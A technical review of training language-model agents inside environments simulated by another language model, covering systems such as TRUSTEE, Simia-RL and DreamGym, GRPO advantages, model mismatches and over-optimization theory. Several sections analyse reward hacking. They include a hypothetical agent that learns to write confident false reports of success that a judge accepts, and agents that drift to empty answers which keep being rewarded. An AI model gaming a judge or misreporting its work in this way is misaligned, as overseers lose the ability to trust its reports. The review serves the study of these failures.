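# Using one language model as the training environment for another: reward reliability and the effect of mismatched models

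## The training loop and the parts a language model can play in it

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers now apply this method to agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks such as searching the web or rebooking a flight by writing text and calling software tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their behaviour.

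Such an agent needs an environment to practise in, with tools that answer its calls, some test of whether it did the job and, in many tasks, a person to talk to. A second language model can supply all of these. The agent model is the one being trained, and the environment model is the one that responds to its actions, scores them, or does both. This setup is quick to build and works for almost any task that someone can describe in words, but whatever the agent learns depends on text that another model generated.

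### The loop and its notation

At each turn the agent model reads an observation, which consists of its instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. It then writes an action, either a message to the user or a tool call (a function name with its arguments). The environment's reply becomes part of the next observation. The trajectory is the full record of actions and replies. When the task ends, the trajectory receives a reward, usually a single number, which the training algorithm uses to update the agent model's parameters. The environment model normally stays fixed, though *GenEnv* (2025) trains a simulator alongside the agent.

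*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) represents an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. The process is a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩, and a language model can supply most of its components.

| Entry | Meaning | In a flight change | Part for a language model |
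|---|---|---|---|
| S | possible states | bookings, fares, the customer's real wish | task writer sets the first state |
| A | possible actions | messages and tool calls | none: the agent model chooses among them |
| P | how an action changes the state | the new booking replaces the old one | tool simulator, simulated user |
| Ω, O | possible observations, and how likely each is | search results, the customer's answers | tool simulator, simulated user |
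| R | reward | whether the agent handled the request properly | judge |
| γ | discount on later rewards | a constant | none |

The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action given the history, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), Tang, Huang and colleagues drop the discount and use one reward per trajectory, so the objective is J(θ) = E[r], the average final reward of an agent model with parameters θ.

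The largest difference from ordinary software is how S is stored, which the first row doesn't show. An airline's booking system keeps S in a database, while a simulator has only its prompt (the instructions, task details and conversation so far) and has to write a reply that fits it.

### One attempt at changing a flight

Tang and colleagues' system, TRUSTEE, uses one model for every part of the environment. Under prompts like theirs, an attempt at a flight change could draw eight outputs from the environment model:

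1. As task writer, it receives a few tool descriptions and writes the task: a customer who knows little about airline rules, a goal (move Friday's flight to Saturday morning for at most $100 extra), a vague opening message, and the tools that a good attempt should use. The agent model gets the opening message and the tool descriptions but not the goal.
2. The agent looks up the customer. The tool simulator makes up a record. In an airline example from Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, the simulator had no stored answer to such a call, so it composed a profile with an address, a birth date and a saved credit card.
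3. The agent asks which day would suit. The simulated user answers Saturday morning. Its instructions say to give information only on request, so the price limit stays unmentioned.
4. The agent searches for flights, and the tool simulator invents two, at $80 and $140 extra.
5. The agent offers the cheaper one and the simulated user accepts.
6. The agent calls the tool that changes bookings. The tool simulator returns a confirmation, although no booking exists anywhere outside the conversation.
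7. The agent reports the change, and the simulated user returns an empty message, which ends the conversation.
8. The judge reads the whole trajectory, together with the hidden goal and the expected tool calls, and returns the reward.

TRUSTEE's judge gives 1 if the attempt meets all the criteria in its prompt, 0 if it meets most of them and −1 otherwise. The tool simulator and the simulated user are also prompted to give a score at every turn, but the default training ignores those scores and uses only the judge's final verdict. In Simia-RL, the system that Li, Inan and colleagues built, the judge gives 1 or 0. Under its prompt for customer-service tasks, satisfying the customer is not enough if the agent broke a policy. If the airline had required a spoken "yes" before any charge, an agent that didn't ask for it would get 0 for an otherwise perfect rebooking.

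### From rewards to updates: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the same task several times and sets how strongly to reinforce each attempt by comparing its reward with the others, rather than using the reward alone. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that needs less memory. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. TRUSTEE runs eight attempts per task, and Simia-RL runs sixteen.

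The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge rewards one flight change out of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the rewarded attempt has an advantage of about 2.47 and each of the other seven about −0.35. If the judge rewards six of the eight, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation to about 0.463, so each success has an advantage of about 0.54 and each failure about −1.62. For a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of a success as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of attempts that the judge accepted. (Li, Jin and colleagues divide by eight instead of seven when calculating the standard deviation, which would make the advantage of a success 2.65 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.)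 If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the training signal weakens (*RePO*, 2025).

The update raises the probability of what the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest, with a cap on how much one training step can change it. In TRUSTEE, every token the agent wrote in an attempt has the same advantage, including tokens from clumsy steps in a successful attempt. The sum excludes tokens from the environment model.

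This arithmetic makes some of a judge's mistakes much more harmful than others. When all eight attempts fail, a group scored by a correct judge contributes nothing, but if the judge wrongly accepts one attempt, that attempt gets the full 2.47. If one attempt succeeds and the judge wrongly accepts a second, both get about 1.62, and the update strengthens the bad attempt as much as the good one. If such errors happen often enough, they lead to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its reward without doing better at the task the reward is meant to measure.

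GRPO's objective usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the agent model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, typically the agent before training. According to *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), the penalty stabilizes training and limits drift. A coefficient sets its weight relative to the reward.

### The alternatives, and why people use a language model anyway

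An executable environment runs real code. For the flight task, it would be a small working reservation system, where changing a booking updates a row in a database and a later lookup returns the updated row. A language model simulator does not guarantee this consistency. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists invented facts, logical inconsistencies and unnoticed state changes among the failures of such simulators, and argues that these failures corrupt the reward. The simulator-to-reality gap is the difference between what a simulator returns and what the real tool or person would return.

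Tang and colleagues think part of this gap is harmless. They argue that it matters less whether a simulated weather service gives Seattle's true temperature than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the answer correctly. This argument is persuasive for a single lookup but less so for a flight change, where the confirmation has to agree with a search result from several turns earlier.

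Rule-based checkers replace only the judge in the environment, comparing the outcome with a stored answer. Lyu and colleagues used one as a gold check, a trusted measure of correctness that is hidden from the agent and gives it no reward. It agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 mathematics responses. In all five disagreements, the answer was correct but lacked the expected box around the result. Rules for tool calls can be more brittle. Tang and colleagues reviewed the 20 attempts by one model that a rule-based scorer had marked wrong and found that ten were correct. Seven of these had failed an exact-match requirement, and three had been compared with a faulty stored answer. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but in both audits the rules erred by rejecting correct work. Such errors slow learning but give the agent nothing to exploit.

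People sometimes confuse judges with reward models trained on human preferences, which are also neural networks. Developers build these reward models by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training a network to score the preferred answer higher. Changing what the network rewards usually means gathering new comparisons and training again. A judge is given its criteria in words, so developers can change them by editing the text. TRUSTEE starts with one criterion, whether the agent met the user's intent, and adds four during training: correct use of the expected tools, no invented facts, no redundant calls, and efficiency. *CM2* (2026) uses a checklist as the reward for tool-using agents. Editable criteria do not make a judge's score trustworthy under training, and trained reward models have the same weakness. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap between a reward model's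 score and the true objective grew with optimization pressure.

The most common reason for using a language model is to avoid the work and expense of building a real environment. Li, Inan and colleagues write that every new executable environment needs its own setup, tool interfaces and reward function, and *CM2* identifies the upkeep of real software interfaces as the basic obstacle to reinforcement learning with tools. *GTM* (2025) replaces such interfaces during training with a single model of 1.5 billion parameters. Mistakes in a simulation also have no real consequences, such as a passenger stranded by a wrongly cancelled ticket. The savings depend on the model, though. A full TRUSTEE run uses on the order of 100 million tokens from the environment model, which made commercial models too expensive for its developers.

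A simulator can also cover a wide range of tools and users. It needs only a tool's name and parameters, so TRUSTEE could draw on descriptions of tools in 49 categories without running any of them. Changing the prompt's wording turns a simulated expert customer into a confused one. A language model can also write the code for an executable environment in advance, but Tang and colleagues object that such environments stay fixed once built, so they may be too easy for a strong agent and too hard for a weak one.

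The last reason is that no rule can check some tasks. A program can confirm that the new flight leaves on Saturday, but it cannot easily tell whether the agent explained the fee clearly or whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. This problem is the hardest to avoid because more engineering does not remove it.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A pairing is the choice of which environment model trains which agent model. The two models in any pairing can be mismatched, meaning they differ in ways that may affect the replies or the reward.

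A family mismatch exists when the agent and the environment model come from different model families. A family is a set of models that share a developer and a line of base models or training data, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Simia-RL has a family mismatch because OpenAI's o4-mini plays the environment for Qwen agents. TRUSTEE avoids one because families use different templates and parsers for tool calls, and this incompatibility kept Tang and colleagues from trying Llama.

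A capability mismatch is a difference in how good the two models are at the task. Tang and colleagues created one by replacing their usual environment model, Qwen3-8B, with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and keeping the agents at 4 or 8 billion.

In an information mismatch, the environment model has facts that the agent lacks, such as the $100 limit in the flight task. Designers create this mismatch on purpose. Tang and colleagues treat it as the source of learning in TRUSTEE, because a judge given the goal can provide the agent with new information even when both are the same model. They consider checking an attempt against a known goal easier than producing a good attempt.

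During training, the agent's outputs drift away from those that the environment model handles well. Lyu and colleagues tested six judges on their agent model's own mathematics answers and found balanced accuracies (the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones) between 0.93 and 0.99. They had also fine-tuned the agent to occasionally give an answer with no mathematics. In some runs, these empty answers became more common until they replaced real ones, and the judge kept accepting them. Those runs had no KL penalty. TRUSTEE and Simia-RL both use a KL penalty with a small coefficient, 0.001, while *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations leave it out.

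Several kinds of mismatch often occur in the same pairing. When o4-mini served as the environment for Qwen2.5-7B, the models differed in both family and capability. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, o4-mini averaged 63.2 and the Qwen model averaged 40.1 at the start of reinforcement learning. In addition, o4-mini had a reference trajectory in its prompt. If a different environment model had produced a better agent, any of these differences could have been the cause, and only experiments that varied one while holding the others fixed could show which.

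## Systems that train agents inside a simulated environment, and their results

Most published systems test whether an agent can practise in a simulated environment and then do better outside it, which is a more basic question than the effect of a mismatch. Simia-RL, TRUSTEE and DreamGym all report this improvement. Simia-RL uses a strong commercial model as the environment, TRUSTEE uses a small free one, and DreamGym trains a model for this purpose.

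### Simia-RL: a stronger model as the environment

Before reinforcement learning, Li, Inan and colleagues trained their agents with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example trajectories. For office work, they started with 76 trajectories that o4-mini had produced on single-application tasks. GPT-5 and o4-mini then expanded these into 30,000 invented trajectories that span several applications. For customer service, they expanded about 5,000 trajectories into 90,000. A language model writes each conversation in a single call, including the tools' outputs, and a program discards any trajectory that uses a nonexistent tool.

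Reinforcement learning follows, with o4-mini simulating the environment. For office tasks, its prompt contains the open application, the valid actions and their formats, the task, the record so far and the agent's latest action. The prompt also includes data from the benchmark's test environment, although Li, Inan and colleagues present their simulator as working without such data. o4-mini checks the latest action against the valid ones and rejects it if the name is wrong or a parameter is missing. Otherwise, it writes a plausible result and marks the action as a success or a failure.

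The prompt for customer-service tasks contains the company's rules, a reference conversation and the history. When the agent calls a tool, o4-mini reuses the result from the reference conversation if there is one and otherwise invents a result. It also writes the customer's next message when the agent is waiting for one. An agent that strays from the reference conversation therefore receives a mixture of recorded and invented facts.

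When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini reads the whole record under a separate prompt and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Under the office version of this prompt, o4-mini must cite evidence and must not treat the agent's claim to have finished as proof of success. But no spreadsheet or calendar exists, so o4-mini has to infer the final state from a record that it partly wrote. Under the customer-service version, a malformed tool call is enough for a reward of 0. Training lasts 64 GRPO steps.

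The main test was OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. The agents practised on tasks with one application and then took tests with two or three. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, were:

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
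| Fine-tuning, then RL in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning in the simulated environment then added 6.9 and 7.2 points on the two OfficeBench test sets, compared with 3.0 and 1.3 in the real environment. Nearly all the OfficeBench scores that Li, Inan and colleagues report for their models are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the simulated environment's lead only two tasks on the first set and about three on the second. They do not report variation across repeated runs, so chance could account for much of the lead.

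On the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 40.1 to 42.8 and Qwen3-8B's from 49.3 to 51.0. These results have no real-environment run to compare with, because τ²-bench itself needs a simulated user.

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the OfficeBench result to the simulator's more detailed error messages. In their example, the real environment returns a fixed failure message, while the simulator, o4-mini, returns a message stating that the chosen time overlaps with a lunch break. The agent then corrects the mistake and receives the reward. Including the reason for a failure makes the agent more likely to succeed on the next try, which gives GRPO more successes to reinforce.

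The same example could also mean that o4-mini was giving the agent hints. o4-mini scores 86.3 and 70.9 on the two OfficeBench tests, far above the agent, and it had the task's data in its prompt. If so, the agent was partly learning from a stronger model, and the simulated environment was only the means of doing so. The agent must still have retained something from the hints, since the benchmark gave none during the test.

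Two further experiments could separate these explanations, but Li, Inan and colleagues ran neither. One is to add detail to the real environment's error messages, which could give the same benefit if detail is what matters. The other is to use a weaker model as the simulator and keep its messages equally long. The advantage should then disappear if it came from the stronger model's knowledge. They also don't describe how the real-environment run computed its reward, so a difference in rewards could have contributed too.

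### TRUSTEE: a small model that knows the answer

TRUSTEE uses Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, instead of a stronger model to simulate every part of the environment. Tang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B itself, and Qwen3-8B-Base, which has only been pre-trained. Each run has 200 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, for a total of 25,600 attempts.

The agent does not see three parts of each task: the user's full intent, a description of the user's expertise (the persona) and the list of expected tool calls. The tool simulator gets the intent, the simulated user gets the intent and the persona, and the judge gets all three. If the agent makes no tool calls in an attempt, a program always assigns a negative reward without using the judge.

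The tasks become harder as the agent improves. A single difficulty number, on a scale such as 1 to 100, rises by 3 when the average reward of a batch is above 0.5 and falls by 3 when it is below 0. It controls:

- how many tools the agent can choose from (1 to 10) and how many it should use (1 to 3)
- how long the conversation should be
- how much guidance the agent's own instructions contain, from several paragraphs down to "You are a helpful assistant"
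- how expert the user is and how vague the opening message is
- how many criteria the judge applies

Half of the tasks draw some of these settings at random from the range allowed so far, which keeps each batch varied. But the difficulty depends on the judge's rewards, so if the judge became more lenient, the tasks would get harder even if the agent had not improved.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the hidden information matters by removing one item at a time from the prompts of the simulated user, the tools and the judge. They evaluated the resulting agents on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures how accurately a model calls tools. Its single-turn parts are called "Non-Live" and "Live".

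| Qwen3-8B as the agent | Non-Live | Live | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 87.77 | 80.31 | 39.88 |
| Full TRUSTEE | 89.65 | 82.16 | 46.38 |
| Without user intent | 88.42 | 80.90 | 43.00 |
| Without persona | 86.73 | 79.20 | 43.12 |
| Without expected calls | 88.42 | 79.94 | 44.38 |

Every removal lowered every score. Without the persona, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one on both single-turn parts. About half of the multi-turn gain remained without the user's intent, even though a judge would seem to need that item most. The environment model may have been able to infer much of the intent from the opening message and the expected calls. Each removal affected both the simulators and the judge, so the experiment can't show which of them depended on the information.

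Tang and colleagues ran similar experiments on the rising difficulty. When they fixed all the settings at their hardest from the start, the multi-turn score was 41.50. When they fixed only the number of tools, it fell to 27.38, well below the untrained model. It is odd that fixing one setting lowered the score more than fixing all of them. Either the settings interact in complicated ways or the scores vary a lot from run to run. If the scores vary that much, the smaller differences in the table above are not reliable either.

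Qwen3-8B-Base gained the most. Its score rose about tenfold on Non-Live, to 83.92, and about fifteenfold on Live, to 72.54. Its multi-turn score rose from 0 to 7.88. Much of the single-turn gain may have come from learning the format of a tool call, since a base model has had little training in it.

Qwen3-8B improved on every score. On τ²-bench, it rose from 24.00% to 26.00% on airline tasks, from 42.98% to 45.61% on retail and from 15.79% to 17.54% on telecom. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 50, 114 and 114 tasks, so the gains amount to one, three and two more solved tasks. The multi-turn gain on BFCL is more convincing because its percentages are consistent with a set of 800 tasks, of which the agent solved 52 more. Qwen3-4B did not improve on Live or on the airline tasks. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model that has already been post-trained is hard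 to improve further.

Tang and colleagues divide the possible sources of improvement into a transfer gain, from an environment model that is better than the agent, and a structural gain, from the hidden information and the design of the tasks. Their evidence for the structural gain is the run in which Qwen3-8B trained against itself, since it had no stronger model to learn from. In Simia-RL, by contrast, hints from o4-mini could explain the result. However, TRUSTEE's tools are mostly stateless, meaning that a call does not change what later calls should return. Tang and colleagues leave open whether a language model can simulate stateful tools, such as a booking system, well enough.

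### DreamGym: an environment model trained on real records

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds DreamGym's environment model, which it calls an experience model, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on recordings of the real environment. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, the recordings consisted of 1,600 human demonstrations and 2,000 trajectories from an expert program and random exploration. For WebArena, a set of working websites modelled on real ones, most came from the best agents on the public leaderboard. A strong language model annotated each step with an explanation of why the action led to its result.

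The experience model works with a short text description of each page, such as a list of its buttons and links, rather than the underlying code. It predicts what happens next from the task, the history and the most similar steps in a store of past experience. It reasons in writing, then outputs the next page and the reward. The reward is 1 if the task is complete at the final step and 0 otherwise. The fine-tuning objective has terms for the reasoning and the next page but no separate term for the reward, so the model learns to judge success only through the written reasoning.

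The experience model also writes new tasks by varying those the agent completes about half the time, because these give GRPO the widest spread of rewards to compare. Each of these parts seems to help. The full system reached 63.9% on WebShop, compared with 59.2% without the store of experience, 57.3% without new tasks and 55.8% without the written reasoning.

Chen and colleagues compared training in DreamGym with training in the real environments, using three agent models and two algorithms (GRPO and PPO). Besides WebShop and WebArena, they used ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks. The GRPO results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, were typical:

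| Training | Real steps during RL | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The DreamGym paper describes agents trained only in DreamGym as on par with those trained in the real WebShop and ALFWorld. This is somewhat generous, since the DreamGym agents scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, by as much as 8.8 points. The table's figure of zero for real data leaves out the real recordings that the experience model learned from.

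The transfer results are stronger. Agents trained in DreamGym and then briefly in the real environment beat agents trained only in the real one in nine of the twelve comparisons, and trailed by at most 1.2 points in the other three. This suggests that simulated training is most useful as preparation for real training, which then corrects some of the errors agents learned from the simulator.

On WebArena, Chen and colleagues report success rates above 30%, but their results table gives 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym. The 30% figure makes sense only as a relative improvement over other methods. The real-environment runs on WebArena were also weak baselines, because the team could operate only four servers and the benchmark's own checker misjudged some attempts. The gain from 6.1% to 9.1% in the table above is five more tasks out of 165.

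### Other ways to divide the work

The fully simulated environment in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) keeps a memory of earlier tool calls and their results in the simulator's prompt. If the agent rephrases an earlier question, the simulator can find the matching entry and give the same answer. The paper reports that this made training much more stable. The memory is a simple substitute for a database, though it handles repeated questions better than changes of state.

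*EnvACE* (2026) uses one model as both the agent and its environment. The model alternates between acting and writing the environment's replies, and a reward for completing the task trains it in both roles. The rationale is that an agent that can predict the result of an action will choose better actions. Because both roles use the same model, the environment changes whenever the agent does, so there is no fixed simulator for comparison.

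The source of the reward also varies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user, built on Gemma3-4B, rates each of the assistant's replies from its own point of view. Assistants trained on these ratings satisfied more items on a checklist than assistants trained on the verdicts of a separate judge, Qwen2.5-14B, and their training took much less computation. Tang and colleagues got mixed results with turn-by-turn scores in TRUSTEE. Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score was 33.00, compared with 35.62 when it was trained on one final verdict, but its Live score rose slightly. They turned each score directly into an advantage without comparing it with other attempts, a design they call naive, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

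The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, which trains agents in persuasion and travel planning by having them practise with simulated users. According to the survey, training tended to collapse early unless supervised fine-tuning came first, and tests with real people confirmed the gains. Such tests are valuable because they don't rely on a language model to imitate users.

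### What developers report about production models

*CM2* calls simulation by language models the dominant approach to training tool-using agents. That may be true of research papers but is harder to confirm for commercial models. Simia-RL, TRUSTEE and DreamGym have co-authors at Microsoft, Tencent and Meta respectively, but the agents they trained by reinforcement learning had at most 8 billion parameters.

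Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides better evidence. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a pipeline that constructs tools, agents and tasks, then generates demonstrations of tool use in simulated and real environments. A company post on the Kimi website also describes simulating tool-using scenarios at scale. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), personal notes on the report, places the tool simulator in the supervised fine-tuning stage. That would make the simulator's role closer to the first stage of Simia-RL's training than to Simia-RL's reinforcement learning.

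The abstract of *Kimi K2* also mentions a reinforcement learning stage with "real and synthetic environments". A synthetic environment could be either a language model or a program that a language model wrote, so this phrase doesn't establish that a language model answered the agent's calls during that stage.

According to the report, Kimi K2 learned partly from rewards that a program or another fixed check could verify, and partly from evaluating its own outputs against written criteria. Model-written rewards have therefore been used in training at the largest scale, with a judge from the same model family as the agent. The finished model's gains can't be credited to these rewards, because its training had many other components.

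### The test of the released Simia-RL model

After training, a model can score well on one benchmark and get worse on another. Tang and colleagues tested the Qwen3-8B model that Li, Inan and colleagues released after Simia-RL training. It scored 2.00 on multi-turn function calling, while the untrained model scored 39.88. The table shows the rest of their results alongside the τ²-bench scores that Li, Inan and colleagues reported.

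| Test | Untrained, tested by Tang | Simia-RL, tested by Tang | Untrained, tested by Li | Simia-RL, tested by Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Non-Live | 87.77 | 32.40 | – | – |
| BFCL Live | 80.31 | 46.20 | – | – |
| BFCL Multi-turn | 39.88 | 2.00 | – | – |
| τ²-bench Airline | 24.00 | 38.00 | 16.0 | 49.0 |
| τ²-bench Retail | 42.98 | 35.09 | 31.6 | 52.9 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 15.79 | 3.51 | – | – |

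Tang and colleagues diagnose severe overfitting, meaning that the model adapted so closely to its training tasks that it lost more general abilities. The only improvement was on airline tasks, which fits this diagnosis because Simia-RL's customer-service training covered airline and retail. But the test does not show that the simulated environment caused the losses.

The supervised fine-tuning is at least as likely to have caused the 38-point loss. It trained all of the model's parameters on tens of thousands of synthetic conversations in a narrow set of formats and domains. In Li, Inan and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's τ²-bench average from 23.8 to 49.3, whereas reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points. The 64 steps of reinforcement learning also used a lower learning rate and a KL penalty. It would be surprising if they changed the model so little on the tasks they trained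 for but lowered its score on others by 38 points. Testing the model on BFCL after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning would largely show which stage caused the loss.

The two teams' measurements also disagree. On retail tasks, Simia-RL training raised the score by 21 points in one team's tests and lowered it by 8 in Tang and colleagues', though both used GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. The untrained model scored higher in Tang and colleagues' tests than in the other team's, and the trained model scored much lower. The setups must have differed, perhaps in the instructions, the turn limit or how the software recognised a tool call. A model that writes its calls in a format the test software cannot read can fail nearly every task without having lost the underlying skill. This possibility is worth checking because the score on simple single-turn calls fell from 87.77 to 32.40.

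The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that Simia-RL's published gains are little evidence of better tool use in general, because they came from benchmarks close to its training data. TRUSTEE, which uses a much wider range of tools, improved Qwen3-8B on all six tests.

### Benchmark gains and the accuracy of the reward

Improvement on a benchmark that was not used in training is good evidence that an agent learned something useful outside the simulator. Qwen3-8B solved 52 more multi-turn tasks after training, which would be unlikely if the rewards had been mostly noise. Li, Inan and colleagues also plotted OfficeBench scores during training. The two-application score rose steadily, so a collapse within the first 64 steps is unlikely.

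An agent can improve on a benchmark while its judge becomes less accurate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed flight changes at the start of training and 30% by the end, because the agent has learned to write more confident reports. The judge still rewards correct attempts, so the agent may keep improving at rebooking. A benchmark that checks only the final booking would show this improvement but not the false reports.

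The training reward cannot reveal this either, since it comes from the same judge. In TRUSTEE, rewards from different steps aren't even comparable, because the difficulty changes. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 of DreamGym's simulated trajectories for consistency, diversity, informativeness and invented facts, but not for whether the rewards were right. Li, Jin and colleagues find a similar gap across the field, with well-established methods for checking an environment's correctness but still little research on its fidelity to the real world.

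Measuring the reward's accuracy would require comparing it with ground truth at several points during training and counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected attempts separately. Researchers could do this for OfficeBench, WebShop and ALFWorld by repeating the agent's actions in the real environments and comparing the outcomes with the simulated verdicts, at least until the real and simulated environments' replies diverged. TRUSTEE's invented tasks have no real counterpart, so people would have to read a sample of the trajectories and judge them independently.

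## What theory says about rewards produced by another model

Theory describes how an optimizer responds to an imperfect reward, which can help predict which of a judge's errors the agent will learn to exploit. Counting the errors at one point in training does not predict this. Most of the theory concerns trained reward models that score single answers, so some results need adjusting for prompted judges and for GRPO.

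### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for response y to task x as a sum:

J(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is the quality the developers want, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases (such as a preference for long answers or self-praise), and ε is noise. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises during training while the average of r_true stays level or falls.

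The training algorithm receives only the sum, so it cannot favour quality over bias. A simplified update shows what follows. Suppose each kind of output becomes more or less common in proportion to its current frequency and to how far its score is above the average. If the noise is independent of the output, the two averages change at these rates:

- average quality: Var(r_true) + Cov(r_true, B)
- average bias: Var(B) + Cov(r_true, B)

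The variances and the covariance are computed over the agent's current outputs. Bias therefore rises faster than quality whenever the outputs vary more in the biased feature than in quality. When every attempt in a group fails, quality doesn't vary at all, so if the judge scores confident reports higher, the whole update goes towards confidence. This is common on hard tasks, where a valid rebooking takes a long series of correct steps but a confident sentence takes only a few words.

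The covariance between quality and the biased feature also matters. If the feature tends to accompany good work, training raises both at first, and in Wang and colleagues' runs the agents began exploiting such biases sooner. Quality falls only if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of quality.

Random errors in a judge's scores mostly average out over many attempts if they are independent each time. If the judge always gives the same text the same wrong score, the error is a bias, however arbitrary it looks, and an agent can learn to exploit it.

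### Over-optimization of a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as an agent optimizes an imperfect one. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

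The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α describes the early gain and β the later loss. This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the agent could move further before the gold score fell. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

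Noise in the proxy can explain part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, only a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality, or half if the variances are equal. But under these assumptions the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

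*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this result to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It found that the same formula fits these methods, so overoptimization still occurs when there is no separate reward model.

The other extension concerns data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

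σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. Doubling this limit takes four times the divergence and roughly the fourth power of pM. If K grows much beyond log(pM), the agent risks over-optimizing. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

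Neither formula gives a safe number of training steps for Simia-RL or TRUSTEE, because a prompted judge is not built from a set of M comparisons and a reward of 0 or 1 cannot keep rising. The order of events is more likely to be the same, with real improvement first and later a decline that does not show up in the training reward. It is unrealistic to expect a judge to be immune to this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a nontrivial reward is unhackable only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward.

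Gao and colleagues also note that correlation between reward models may limit how well the study's results transfer. Their gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture, so an error common to both would have counted as correct. The same problem arises whenever one language model checks a related one.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward can also fail by giving the agent too little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. Reward variance is how much its scores vary over the outputs a particular agent produces for a prompt. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 ranks them as accurately as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but its reward variance is much lower.

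They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one good output a much higher score than everything else. The simplified update above leads to a similar conclusion, because quality improves at a rate equal to the correlation between score and quality multiplied by both standard deviations. Accuracy affects the correlation, and reward variance is the square of the score's standard deviation.

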